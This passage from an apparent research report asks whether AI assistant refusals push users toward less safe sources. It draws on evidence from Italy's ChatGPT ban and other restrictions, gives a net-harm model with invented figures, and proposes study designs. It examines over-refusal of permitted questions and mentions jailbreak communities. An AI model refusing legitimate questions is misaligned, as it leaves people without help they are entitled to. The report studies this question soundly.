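Both communities shrank after they moved, but some signs of radicalisation rose. As with Instagram's altered eating-disorder tags, the average post may look more extreme only because moderate members have left. The analysis of individual users, which follows the same people before and after the move, shows whether those who stayed became more extreme.

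Whether such a move reduces harm depends on both changes. If a community keeps a share *k* of its posts and the average post becomes *r* times as harmful, the total harm from its posts falls when

$$k \, r < 1$$

For example, a community that keeps half of its posts, each 50% more harmful than before, produces 25% less harm in total. But this calculation is valid only if harm can be added up across posts. If the main danger is that a few members become violent, a smaller and more extreme group could be worse than a larger one.

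As with the forum that replaced Reddit's banned suicide community, data on the new sites don't cover everyone who left. Some former members may have joined other Reddit communities or other social networks, and some may have lost interest.

People refused by an AI assistant are in a very different situation from these groups, whose members knew one another and were told where to go. An assistant's users don't form a group in this way, so each refused person has to think of an alternative alone, unless they belong to a jailbreak community or another group that shares alternatives.

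### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. Of these cases, this one is the most like an AI refusal in the type of service involved, but the block applied to everyone in Italy and to every kind of question.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the generalised synthetic control method to compare Italy with other EU countries during Italy's ChatGPT ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than the method predicted. The increase faded after the first day and averaged 21 points over the working week. These points are on Google's 0-to-100 scale of relative search interest and are not percentages of all Italian searches.

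The researchers also looked at Tor, because searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one. In Italy, the number of people connecting to Tor through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are hard for firewalls to recognise, rose by about 10%. Ordinary Tor use barely changed. The difference makes sense if people wanted to reach ChatGPT, which could block connections it recognised as coming from Tor.

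All of this is evidence that people kept trying to use restricted services. It doesn't show how many people turned to a different chatbot, a search engine or a forum, or how many of those who searched for a VPN had used ChatGPT before the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky originally thought that getting around the ban had interrupted people's work. On GitHub, they found that Italian developers who listed an organisation on their profile were about half as likely to release software in the first two business days after the ban. Releases then recovered, which seemed to fit with developers spending two days finding a way back to ChatGPT.

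The later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), no longer reports this fall. Using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, the researchers found no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The paper still reports a jump in VPN searches and Tor use, but describes the evidence of adaptation as tentative. People seem to have looked for ways around the ban, but the evidence that it disrupted their work is now much weaker.

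*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the same ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after. It compares GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 users in total. Coding activity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the newest users.

They tested whether users switched to another AI tool. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a developer types, stayed available during the ban but supported only some programming languages. If many people had replaced ChatGPT with Copilot, activity should have fallen less in projects that used only supported languages. It fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects that used only unsupported ones.

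Bonabi and colleagues conclude that the two falls are similar and that few developers switched. But the 3.3-point difference between the falls is in the direction that switching would cause, and its margin of error is about nine points either way if the two estimates are independent. The test therefore can't rule out a moderate amount of switching. Copilot's price is better evidence that few people moved to it, because many developers on public projects are volunteers who had been using ChatGPT for free.

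The researchers also repeated the analysis for only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have started using a VPN. The results were similar, which they take as a sign that VPNs made little difference. Kreitmeir and Raschky's data undermine this check, because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. Anyone who installed one that morning would have been back on ChatGPT for most of the week.

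The two teams also disagree about which chatbots Italians could have used instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European launch to May 2024. If the later date is right, Italians had fewer similar chatbots to choose from than someone refused by a chatbot has now. That would have made a VPN more attractive then, since today another free assistant may be just as good.

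### Were people worse off without ChatGPT?

The third condition for refusals to backfire is that changing sources affects what happens to the person. The two Italian studies seem to conflict on this point, since less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT in one and worse in the other. One reason may be that Kreitmeir and Raschky covered only the first four working days, and the gain they found shrank after the second day. The studies also define inexperience differently and count different activities as output.

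Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants, but they illustrate why people might benefit from losing an unreliable source even if they wanted to keep it.

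An assistant can also weaken the sources people would return to without it. Bonabi and colleagues cite research by Burtch and colleagues showing that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, after ChatGPT's release, although activity on Reddit was unaffected. With fewer new questions, a forum is less likely to cover recent problems. Someone refused by an assistant may then find older threads and fewer people to correct mistakes, which would make turning to the forum more harmful than it was before assistants existed.

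### When does a restriction move people?

These cases differ in how easily people could switch, whether the law allowed what they were looking for, and how much they wanted it. None of the studies measured this last factor, so the table's entries for it are rough judgements.

| Restriction | Ease of switching | Legality | Likely need | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks on pornography | Easy, as a well-known rival stayed open | Legal for adults | Moderate, recurring | The rival picked up about a third of the lost searches |
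| Blocked searches for abuse material | Easy to reach Yandex, harder to use hidden networks | Illegal in the US | Varied | Searches fell by 67%, with no rise on Yandex |
| Sanctions on Reddit communities | Easy, as the communities promoted their new sites | Mostly legal | Strong among committed members | The communities re-formed but shrank |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Easy with a VPN, but few similar chatbots | Legal | Moderate, often for work | VPN searches rose, with no clear move to Copilot |

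XVideos and Yandex were both free, open and one click away, but only XVideos gained noticeably, so ease of switching doesn't explain the results by itself. Legality seems more likely to explain the difference. An adult who moved from Pornhub to XVideos had little to fear, while someone looking for abuse material had just been reminded that it was a crime. Many of those willing to take the risk on Yandex may already have been using it.

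Two studies of internet censorship in China suggest that habit also matters. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that Chinese users turned to circumvention tools when the government suddenly blocked Instagram. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Chen and Yang (2019) gave a random group of Chinese internet users access to such tools and found that this increased their demand for uncensored information only when they were also encouraged to use the access. People may work hard to regain something they use every day, while others ignore a free alternative. For the same reason, the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face may make little difference to most users who are refused.

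Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. Habit could be especially strong among its teenage users, some of whom had probably come to treat a character as a companion. Losing that companion would give them a more lasting reason to find a substitute than one unanswered question would. They could persist with Character.AI by giving a false age or move to another companion app.

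Some moves are also brief. When the US government moved to force the sale of TikTok, more than three million users joined Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, within two days, but Lang and colleagues note that they didn't stay long. A study of only those two days would have missed their departure. After an AI refuses a question, however, even a brief move to another source may be harmful, because a single wrong answer can lead someone to take a dangerous dose.

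### Which cases resemble a refused question?

The blocked searches are the most similar in form to an assistant's refusal, because Google and Microsoft restricted particular requests and left the rest of the service open. Google's newer warning is even more similar, because the user reads a message and then decides what to do next. But most of what assistants refuse is legal to ask about. A student who wants to know whether two pills are safe together has no reason to fear the police for reading a forum, so the large fall that Steel found is a poor guide to what the student would do. It may be a better guide for someone who wants help committing a crime.

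The student is closer to an adult blocked by Pornhub in how legal and easy it is to switch. The age-check results suggest that a substantial minority of demand can move to a well-known alternative within weeks, even when total demand falls. However, one pornographic site can largely replace another, while the student needs a correct answer to a specific question and may need it tonight.

Except for the blocked searches, all these restrictions closed a whole service to some users. A closure is more likely to displace users than a single refusal, because a refused user can reword the question and try again in seconds, which is easier than installing a VPN. Closures also make the news, and in Italy people shared online guides to getting around the ban, whereas a refusal happens in private and nobody suggests where to go next.

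Repeated refusals could make an AI assistant more like a restricted service. If an assistant refuses someone's questions about drugs five times, they may stop asking it about drugs but still use it for homework and recipes. For that subject, the assistant is then as unavailable to them as Pornhub is to someone in Texas, and they are likely to start with a forum next time.

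## How could displacement after AI refusals be measured?

Researchers could measure displacement after AI refusals, but they would have to combine several imperfect kinds of study. Studies of restricted websites could use public search data and a known start date for the restriction. Researchers studying refusals have neither, because refusals happen in private conversations, and the person's next step may be on another device or in a pharmacy.

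### What researchers would need to estimate

Critics say that refusals cause harm. To test this, researchers would need to know how much harm comes to the people an assistant refuses, minus the harm that would have come to the same people if it had answered. Let $s_j$ be the share of refused people who take next step *j*, $h_j$ the rate of harm after that step, and $h_A$ the rate of harm after an answer. The net harm of refusing is

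$$\Delta = \sum_j s_j h_j - h_A$$

A positive result means that refusing does more harm than answering. In the following example, all the numbers are invented, and 2 in 1,000 people come to harm if the assistant answers:

| Next step after a refusal | Share | Harm per 1,000 | Share × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a professional | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Goes to a worse source | 30% | 6 | 1.80 |
| Gives up the search | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
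| Total | 100% | | 2.45 |

Refusing harms 2.45 people in 1,000, which is 0.45 more than answering. Whether it does more harm than answering depends on how many people go to the worse source. Suppose that 10% still see a professional, a share *w* go to the worse source and the rest give up. The two policies then do equal harm when

$$0.05 + 6w + (0.9 - w) = 2$$

which gives *w* = 21%. If 15% went to the worse source, refusing would be the safer policy, even though that source is three times as dangerous as the assistant.

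The example assumes that people who give up are safer than people who get an answer, which is unlikely when the answer would have warned them of a danger. If giving up carried a risk of 3 in 1,000, refusing would do more harm than answering even if nobody went to a worse source. The extra harm would then come from the lack of a warning, and a study that measured only displacement would miss it.

The example also leaves out people who reword a refused question and try again. If half of the refused people did this and got the usual answer, while the rest behaved as in the table, the net harm would halve to 0.225 per 1,000.

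The comparison should involve the same people because those who go to a forum may already be at higher risk than those who give up. If researchers compared harm among forum readers with harm among all the people an assistant answered, they could attribute to the forum a risk that its readers already had. The best substitute for comparing the same people is to compare two randomly assigned groups, which should be similar at the start.

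The displacement share needs a comparison group too. If 35% of people open a forum after a refusal, but 20% would have opened it after an answer, the refusal displaced only 15% of people. The net-harm formula doesn't need this subtraction, because $h_A$ already includes harm to people who got an answer and read the forum anyway.

In computer security, most of the harm may fall on people other than the refused user. Researchers would have to count the attacks that refused users go on to commit and measure the damage that defenders suffer while they look for another model.

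### How many people would a study need?

The most direct study would randomly assign people to a refusal or an answer and count how many in each group come to harm. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. They also commonly set two-sided significance at 5%, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the rates in the two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

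$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The table applies this formula to several invented comparisons:

| What the study compares | Rates | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement share after two kinds of refusal | 15% and 10% | 680 people |
| The same, if another 20% use the other source anyway | 35% and 30% | 1,370 people |
| Dangerous answers from two sources | 12% and 6% | 350 answers |
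| Harm after a refusal and after an answer | 2.45 and 2 per 1,000 | 172,000 people |
| The same, if half of refused people persist and get an answer | 2.225 and 2 per 1,000 | 650,000 people |

A study of harm needs so many people because harm is rare and the two rates are close. Paying both groups of 172,000 for one session would cost about $1 million at the rate used in an experiment on AI refusals described below, where each participant received $2.94 for about 17 minutes. It would be much harder to find 344,000 people who have a risky question, agree to take part and later report honestly what happened.

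A university team could recruit 680 people per group or collect 350 answers from each source. Researchers would therefore do better to measure users' movement between sources and answer quality first, then use the formula and those results to estimate harm.

### Randomising the reply

A randomized trial could measure displacement by having people bring their own drug questions to an AI assistant set up for the study over several weeks. When someone asked a question that careful developers disagree about answering, the assistant would randomly give a hard refusal, a safe completion or a full answer. Researchers would message the person the next day to ask what they had done, and again a month later to ask what had happened.

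Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. Zheng and colleagues randomised the style of reply, but their participants had imagined motives and gave their ratings immediately. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, assigned 599 people to an assistant that declined to answer zero, two or four of 18 questions. The researchers chose the questions, and the assistant declined because it lacked reliable information, not for safety reasons.

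Their results still suggest that a displacement trial should vary how often the assistant refuses. When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, but when refusals were twice as common, a reason made no clear difference. Someone who accepts one explained refusal may therefore leave after several.

Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they could partly tell that the false answers were less accurate than true ones. Measuring user satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring harm.

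In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute asked people whether they had followed a chatbot's advice in real life. First, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned for a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Without the control group, the 75.6% would have looked like the effect of asking for personal advice.

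Some users are harder to survey a second time. *Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 study of people who used Character.AI, began with 1,182 participants, but only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey. A displacement study that lost this many people would underestimate displacement if those who moved were less likely to reply. Suppose 30% of refused people went to a forum, and 30% of them answered the follow-up, compared with 40% of those who didn't go. Only about 24% of respondents would then be people who had moved.

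Researchers would also have to keep participants in the analysis after they stop using the study assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial of personalised chatbots with 992 people and excluded anyone who missed a daily session. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of repeated use, but in a displacement trial the people who stop coming back may be the ones who have found another source.

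Participants would also still have their usual assistant. If the study assistant refused, many might ask ChatGPT instead, which takes little effort and may be what they would have used anyway. The trial would then overstate how readily people leave an assistant they know. A developer could avoid this by running the trial inside its own product, with users who agreed to take part.

### What browsing panels can see

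Members of a browsing panel let software record the websites they visit. These records can reveal switches to other sources that people forget or don't want to mention, but most panels weren't designed to detect AI refusals.

*The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a panel in the United States and Great Britain that recorded when people prompted assistants and which websites they visited before and after. With each user weighted equally, 33.8% of assistant sessions had a web search before the first message and 24.4% had one after the last. Someone who is refused may therefore return to a forum they were already reading, and a study that looked only at what followed the refusal would wrongly count them as displaced.

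The panel's records didn't include the text of prompts and replies, so they couldn't show whether an assistant had refused. They also didn't cover assistants' mobile apps. Iannelli and Ai work for the company Scrunch AI and don't publish the panel's size, which they consider commercially sensitive.

Other panels have similar gaps. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) describes data from Comscore, a company that measures web use, in which background requests show when someone opens a ChatGPT conversation or sends a message. But the data cover a household's computer, so a parent's refused question could appear just before a teenager's visit to a drug forum.

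*Exposed* (2025) used a panel from the polling company YouGov, whose software recorded more than six million visits by 1,134 people in a month. The data showed when someone had used Google but not what they had searched for. Even with full records, a panel of this size would probably contain very few relevant refusals. If each person sent 100 prompts a month, one in 1,000 prompts was a drug question, and assistants refused a tenth of those (all invented figures), the panel would record about 11 refusals in that month.

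Timing is another source of bias. People tend to ask chatbots questions while they are already busy online, so their searches may rise afterwards whatever the chatbot replied. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) tested this by adding timestamps to people's browsing records at times when nothing had happened. Searches rose about three quarters as much after these timestamps as after real AI replies. When the comparison used moments with similar recent activity, most of the apparent effect of the replies disappeared.

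A displacement study could reduce this bias by comparing what people do after refusals with what they do after answers, rather than at ordinary moments, since refusals and answers both follow a question. But assistants refuse different questions from the ones they answer, and the question itself may affect what people do next. Someone worried about an overdose may search frantically after either reply. Researchers would need to compare people who asked nearly the same question, as Kireyev did with chat logs.

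Researchers could recruit a panel of people who often ask about drugs and install software that labels each reply on the person's own device. The software could record, for example, that an assistant refused a drug question at 9.14 pm and the person opened a forum at 9.20, without sending the text to researchers. However, panel members would know they were being recorded, and people with the most sensitive questions might refuse to join or switch to another device.

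### Using the dates of policy changes

If an assistant suddenly starts refusing requests about a subject, researchers can check whether visits to other sources rise at the same time. If users' behaviour didn't cause the change, researchers could use a synthetic control, as in the study of age checks on pornography sites.

Developers don't always announce such changes, so researchers need to find the dates themselves. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, an auditing system that publishes its results. About every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages on average and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%.

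In one abrupt shift the system detected, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while GPT-5's didn't rise. When only one model's refusal rate changes like this, users of the other model can serve as a comparison group, provided that they resemble the first model's users and don't switch models because of the change.

A rise in searches that coincides with a rise in AI refusals may have another cause. In the first week of September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, because it began to refuse two pages. In the same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that allowed private individuals to sue distributors of abortion pills. Searches for information about the pills would probably have risen that week even without the refusals, so a study that attributed the rise to them could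 mistake the effect of the news for displacement.

A single test can mislead too, since a model may sometimes refuse a page and sometimes repeat it. After GPT-4.1 also began to refuse pages about abortion, Dai and colleagues ran some of them 100 times each. The model refused "Anti-abortion movements", a page it hadn't refused before, 75 times, and never refused an unrelated page. Repeated runs can distinguish a policy change from chance, but they are expensive. The researchers estimate that one weekly run for each model would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repetition could multiply this by 100.

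The system mostly finds refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't repeat", so it doesn't count replies that leave out the dangerous part without saying so or offer a summary instead. These replies become more common as developers replace hard refusals with safe completions, so the measured refusal rate could fall while users still don't get what they asked for.

AI Watchman would need changes before it could establish when models refused drug questions. Its prompts would have to be real drug questions, because an encyclopedia page doesn't test how a model responds when someone asks whether they can take two pills together. Human graders would have to check a sample of the replies. The system also queries the models through developer APIs, which may behave differently from the apps most people use.

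Even with a precise date, the effect on harm would be hard to detect. Suppose a new policy raised the share of drug questions an assistant refused from 10% to 20%, so that only one person in ten got a different reply. With the invented harm rates above, the rate of harm among everyone who asked would rise from 2.045 to 2.09 per 1,000. Detecting that rise would take about 16 million people before the change and as many after it. Searches for a particular forum or drug service might change more noticeably.

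### Asking people at drug services and on forums

Drug services could ask every new client whether they had asked an AI assistant first, whether it had answered, and why they came. Forums could ask new members the same questions. Such surveys would be cheap and would reach people who don't join browsing panels. They could also show why someone went from an assistant to another source, while web records can only show that they did. For example, someone might say the assistant had answered but they wanted to hear from a person who had taken the drug.

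These surveys recruit people where they ended up, so a forum survey misses people who gave up searching, and a clinic survey misses people who never reached a clinic. If an assistant refuses 1,000 people and 300 of them go to a forum with 10,000 visitors, only 3% of the visitors would say a refusal brought them there, even though 30% of the refused people went there.

Surveys of people who use uncensored models would have the same problem, even if they excluded people who came for privacy or role-play and had never been refused. If 500 of a service's users say another assistant had refused them, the displacement share could be large or tiny, depending on whether that assistant had refused 1,000 people or 100,000.

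A survey of the general population would include people who gave up after a refusal. It would have to be large, because few respondents would have been refused recently. Of the 995 people in the Rutgers survey, 321 had asked AI about drugs. If 10% (an invented figure) of them had been refused in the past month, that would be 32 people. Estimating the share of refused people who turn to each source, to within about five percentage points, would take about 320 of them, which would mean surveying roughly 10,000 people.

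All surveys depend on memory. Someone who asked an assistant, a friend and a forum on the same night may not remember the order a month later. People may also blame a refusal for a choice they would have made anyway. Asking only about the last 24 hours would reduce these errors but capture fewer refusals. Surveys also exclude anyone who died before they could be asked.

### Grading the answers blind

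A user's move to another source after a refusal matters only if that source is less safe. Researchers could test this by extending a blind comparison of assistants and forums to include an uncensored model and a pharmacist. The comparison could use questions that assistants have refused, with the consent of the users who asked them.

It would be difficult to blind graders to the source of an answer, because they could probably recognise a forum post by its slang and a chatbot's reply by its bullet points. Researchers could rewrite every answer in the same plain style, but this might remove something that affects safety, such as an obvious joke or an urgent tone. To test for this, they could give some graders the original answers and others the rewritten ones, then check whether the two groups rank the sources differently.

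The questions used to compare sources need to come from people who were refused, because researchers who write their own may choose textbook cases that every source answers well. Posting invented emergencies on a forum would waste its members' time and worry them, so it would be better to match refused questions with existing threads.

Automated graders could cover more answers, but experts would need to check their ratings. Luettgau and colleagues trained a model on ratings by clinicians and other licensed professionals, and it separated safe advice from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. If a grader were right 96% of the time about both safe and dangerous answers, and 20 of 1,000 answers were dangerous, it would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 39 safe ones. About two thirds of its warnings would be false.

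To turn grades into harm, researchers would have to estimate what people do with a dangerous answer. If 12% of a forum's answers are dangerous, 75% of readers follow them and one in 50 of those is injured, the forum's answers injure

$$0.12 \times 0.75 \times 0.02 = 1.8 \text{ per } 1{,}000$$

readers. The 75% is close to the share who told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but people may trust a stranger on a forum less. The other two figures are invented. The share injured is likely to be the hardest to find, because hospital records don't usually say where a patient got advice.

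### What only developers can see

Developers of AI assistants know which requests their models refused, what the person had said before, whether the same account tried again, and when a policy or filter changed. They could randomly assign users different styles of refusal and compare how many return, and they have enough users to detect small differences.

Chat logs don't show why a user stops writing after a refusal. The record is the same whether the user went to a forum (the worst outcome), phoned a pharmacist, or dropped a dangerous plan (the best).

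Linking the log to a browsing panel would help only partly. Iannelli and Ai warn that a session with no web activity doesn't prove that the person found what they needed. The share of such sessions also depends on the definition of a session. When they ended a session after 15 minutes without activity, 46.9% of sessions with an assistant had no visits to other websites, but the share fell to 29.2% when they allowed gaps of up to an hour. Given enough time, nearly everyone visits another site, but the visit may have nothing to do with the question.

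*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes that developers' data show a lot about what people do inside chatbots but little about what they do elsewhere. The most informative study would therefore combine a developer's record of refusals with a follow-up survey or browsing data from the same people, with their permission. The developer could provide just the subject, the style of reply, the time and whether the person tried again, without sharing whole conversations.

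Outside researchers should decide in advance what to publish and have the right to publish it, because a developer has an interest in finding that its refusals are harmless, or that a rival's less restrictive model attracts its users. Even without access to individual records, researchers could learn a lot if developers published how often their models refuse requests on each subject and when their rules changed.

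### Ethics and privacy

Some of the most informative trials would be unethical. No researcher could randomly give suicide methods to people who ask for them, or give a bare refusal to someone who has just taken a dangerous mixture of drugs. A trial could compare ways of declining a request for methods if every version offered support. A drug trial would need to give every participant emergency advice and any warning about a deadly combination.

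These protections limit what a trial can find. If every refusal includes the most important warning, the trial can't measure the harm of refusals that leave it out. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Using it was right, but in a displacement trial such a filter would make answers safer than the ones the public gets, so the trial would underestimate $h_A$ and make refusing look worse than it is.

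A refusal may matter most to people in crisis, but ethical concerns can keep them out of studies. Luettgau and colleagues studied a single conversation in the general population instead, and write that it would be ethically very challenging to vary how serious participants' problems were.

Researchers can use scripts instead of people for part of the work without putting anyone at risk, as in the suicide study by Nepal and colleagues. But they can't use scripts to measure whether people turn to other sources, such as forums, after a refusal.

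Before their main study, Akbulut and colleagues tested their chatbots on 119 people, found that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions. At the end of the main study, they told participants which group they had been in and let them have their data permanently removed. A displacement trial would need the same safeguards, plus a rule for stopping early if one group came to more harm and a plan for responding if someone's follow-up reply suggested they were in danger.

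Asking for consent could affect the results, because people who know that a study is about where they go after a refusal may behave differently, perhaps by visiting a doctor instead of a forum. Researchers could tell participants only that the assistant's replies will vary and that there will be questions later, then explain the exact purpose at the end. An ethics board would have to decide whether that was enough for informed consent in a study involving questions about drugs.

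A record that someone asked about an illegal drug could hurt them if it reached an employer, a relative or the police. Iannelli and Ai protected their panel's privacy by leaving out the text of conversations, but this also kept them from seeing refusals. Labelling replies on the person's device and then deleting the text would be a reasonable compromise, though a label such as "refused drug question" is still sensitive.

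### What would count against the displacement claim?

Before a study, researchers should say which results would weaken the claim that refusals push users to less safe sources. Otherwise, if the study finds no displacement, the claim's supporters could say that people had moved somewhere the study didn't track. Iannelli and Ai set a useful example by listing the evidence that would overturn each of their main findings.

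For refusals to backfire, they must first cause people to turn to other sources. This condition would not be met if people were no more likely to use another source after a refusal than after an answer to a similar question. A study that finds no difference is informative only if it is large enough. If 10% of people in each of two groups of 680 used another source, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points. That would rule out a large effect, whereas the same result from groups of 50 would rule out very little.

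Evidence that most people who were refused soon got an answer from the same assistant would also count against displacement. A sharp rise in refusals of drug questions at a known time, with no change in visits to drug forums, would count against it too, if the data covered the forums people use.

The second condition would fail if blind graders found that the sources people moved to were as safe as the assistant's answers. The result could differ by subject. Drug forums might be as safe as the assistant on common combinations but less safe on prescription sedatives, in which case the claim would hold only for sedatives.

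The third condition is the hardest to test directly because it concerns harm. But a study of movement could still count against it if the share of people going to worse sources was well below the break-even point, which is 21% with the invented figures. Real harm rates would give a different threshold, and researchers would have to report it as a range because they would know some of those rates only roughly. If every plausible share fell within that range, the study couldn't settle the question.
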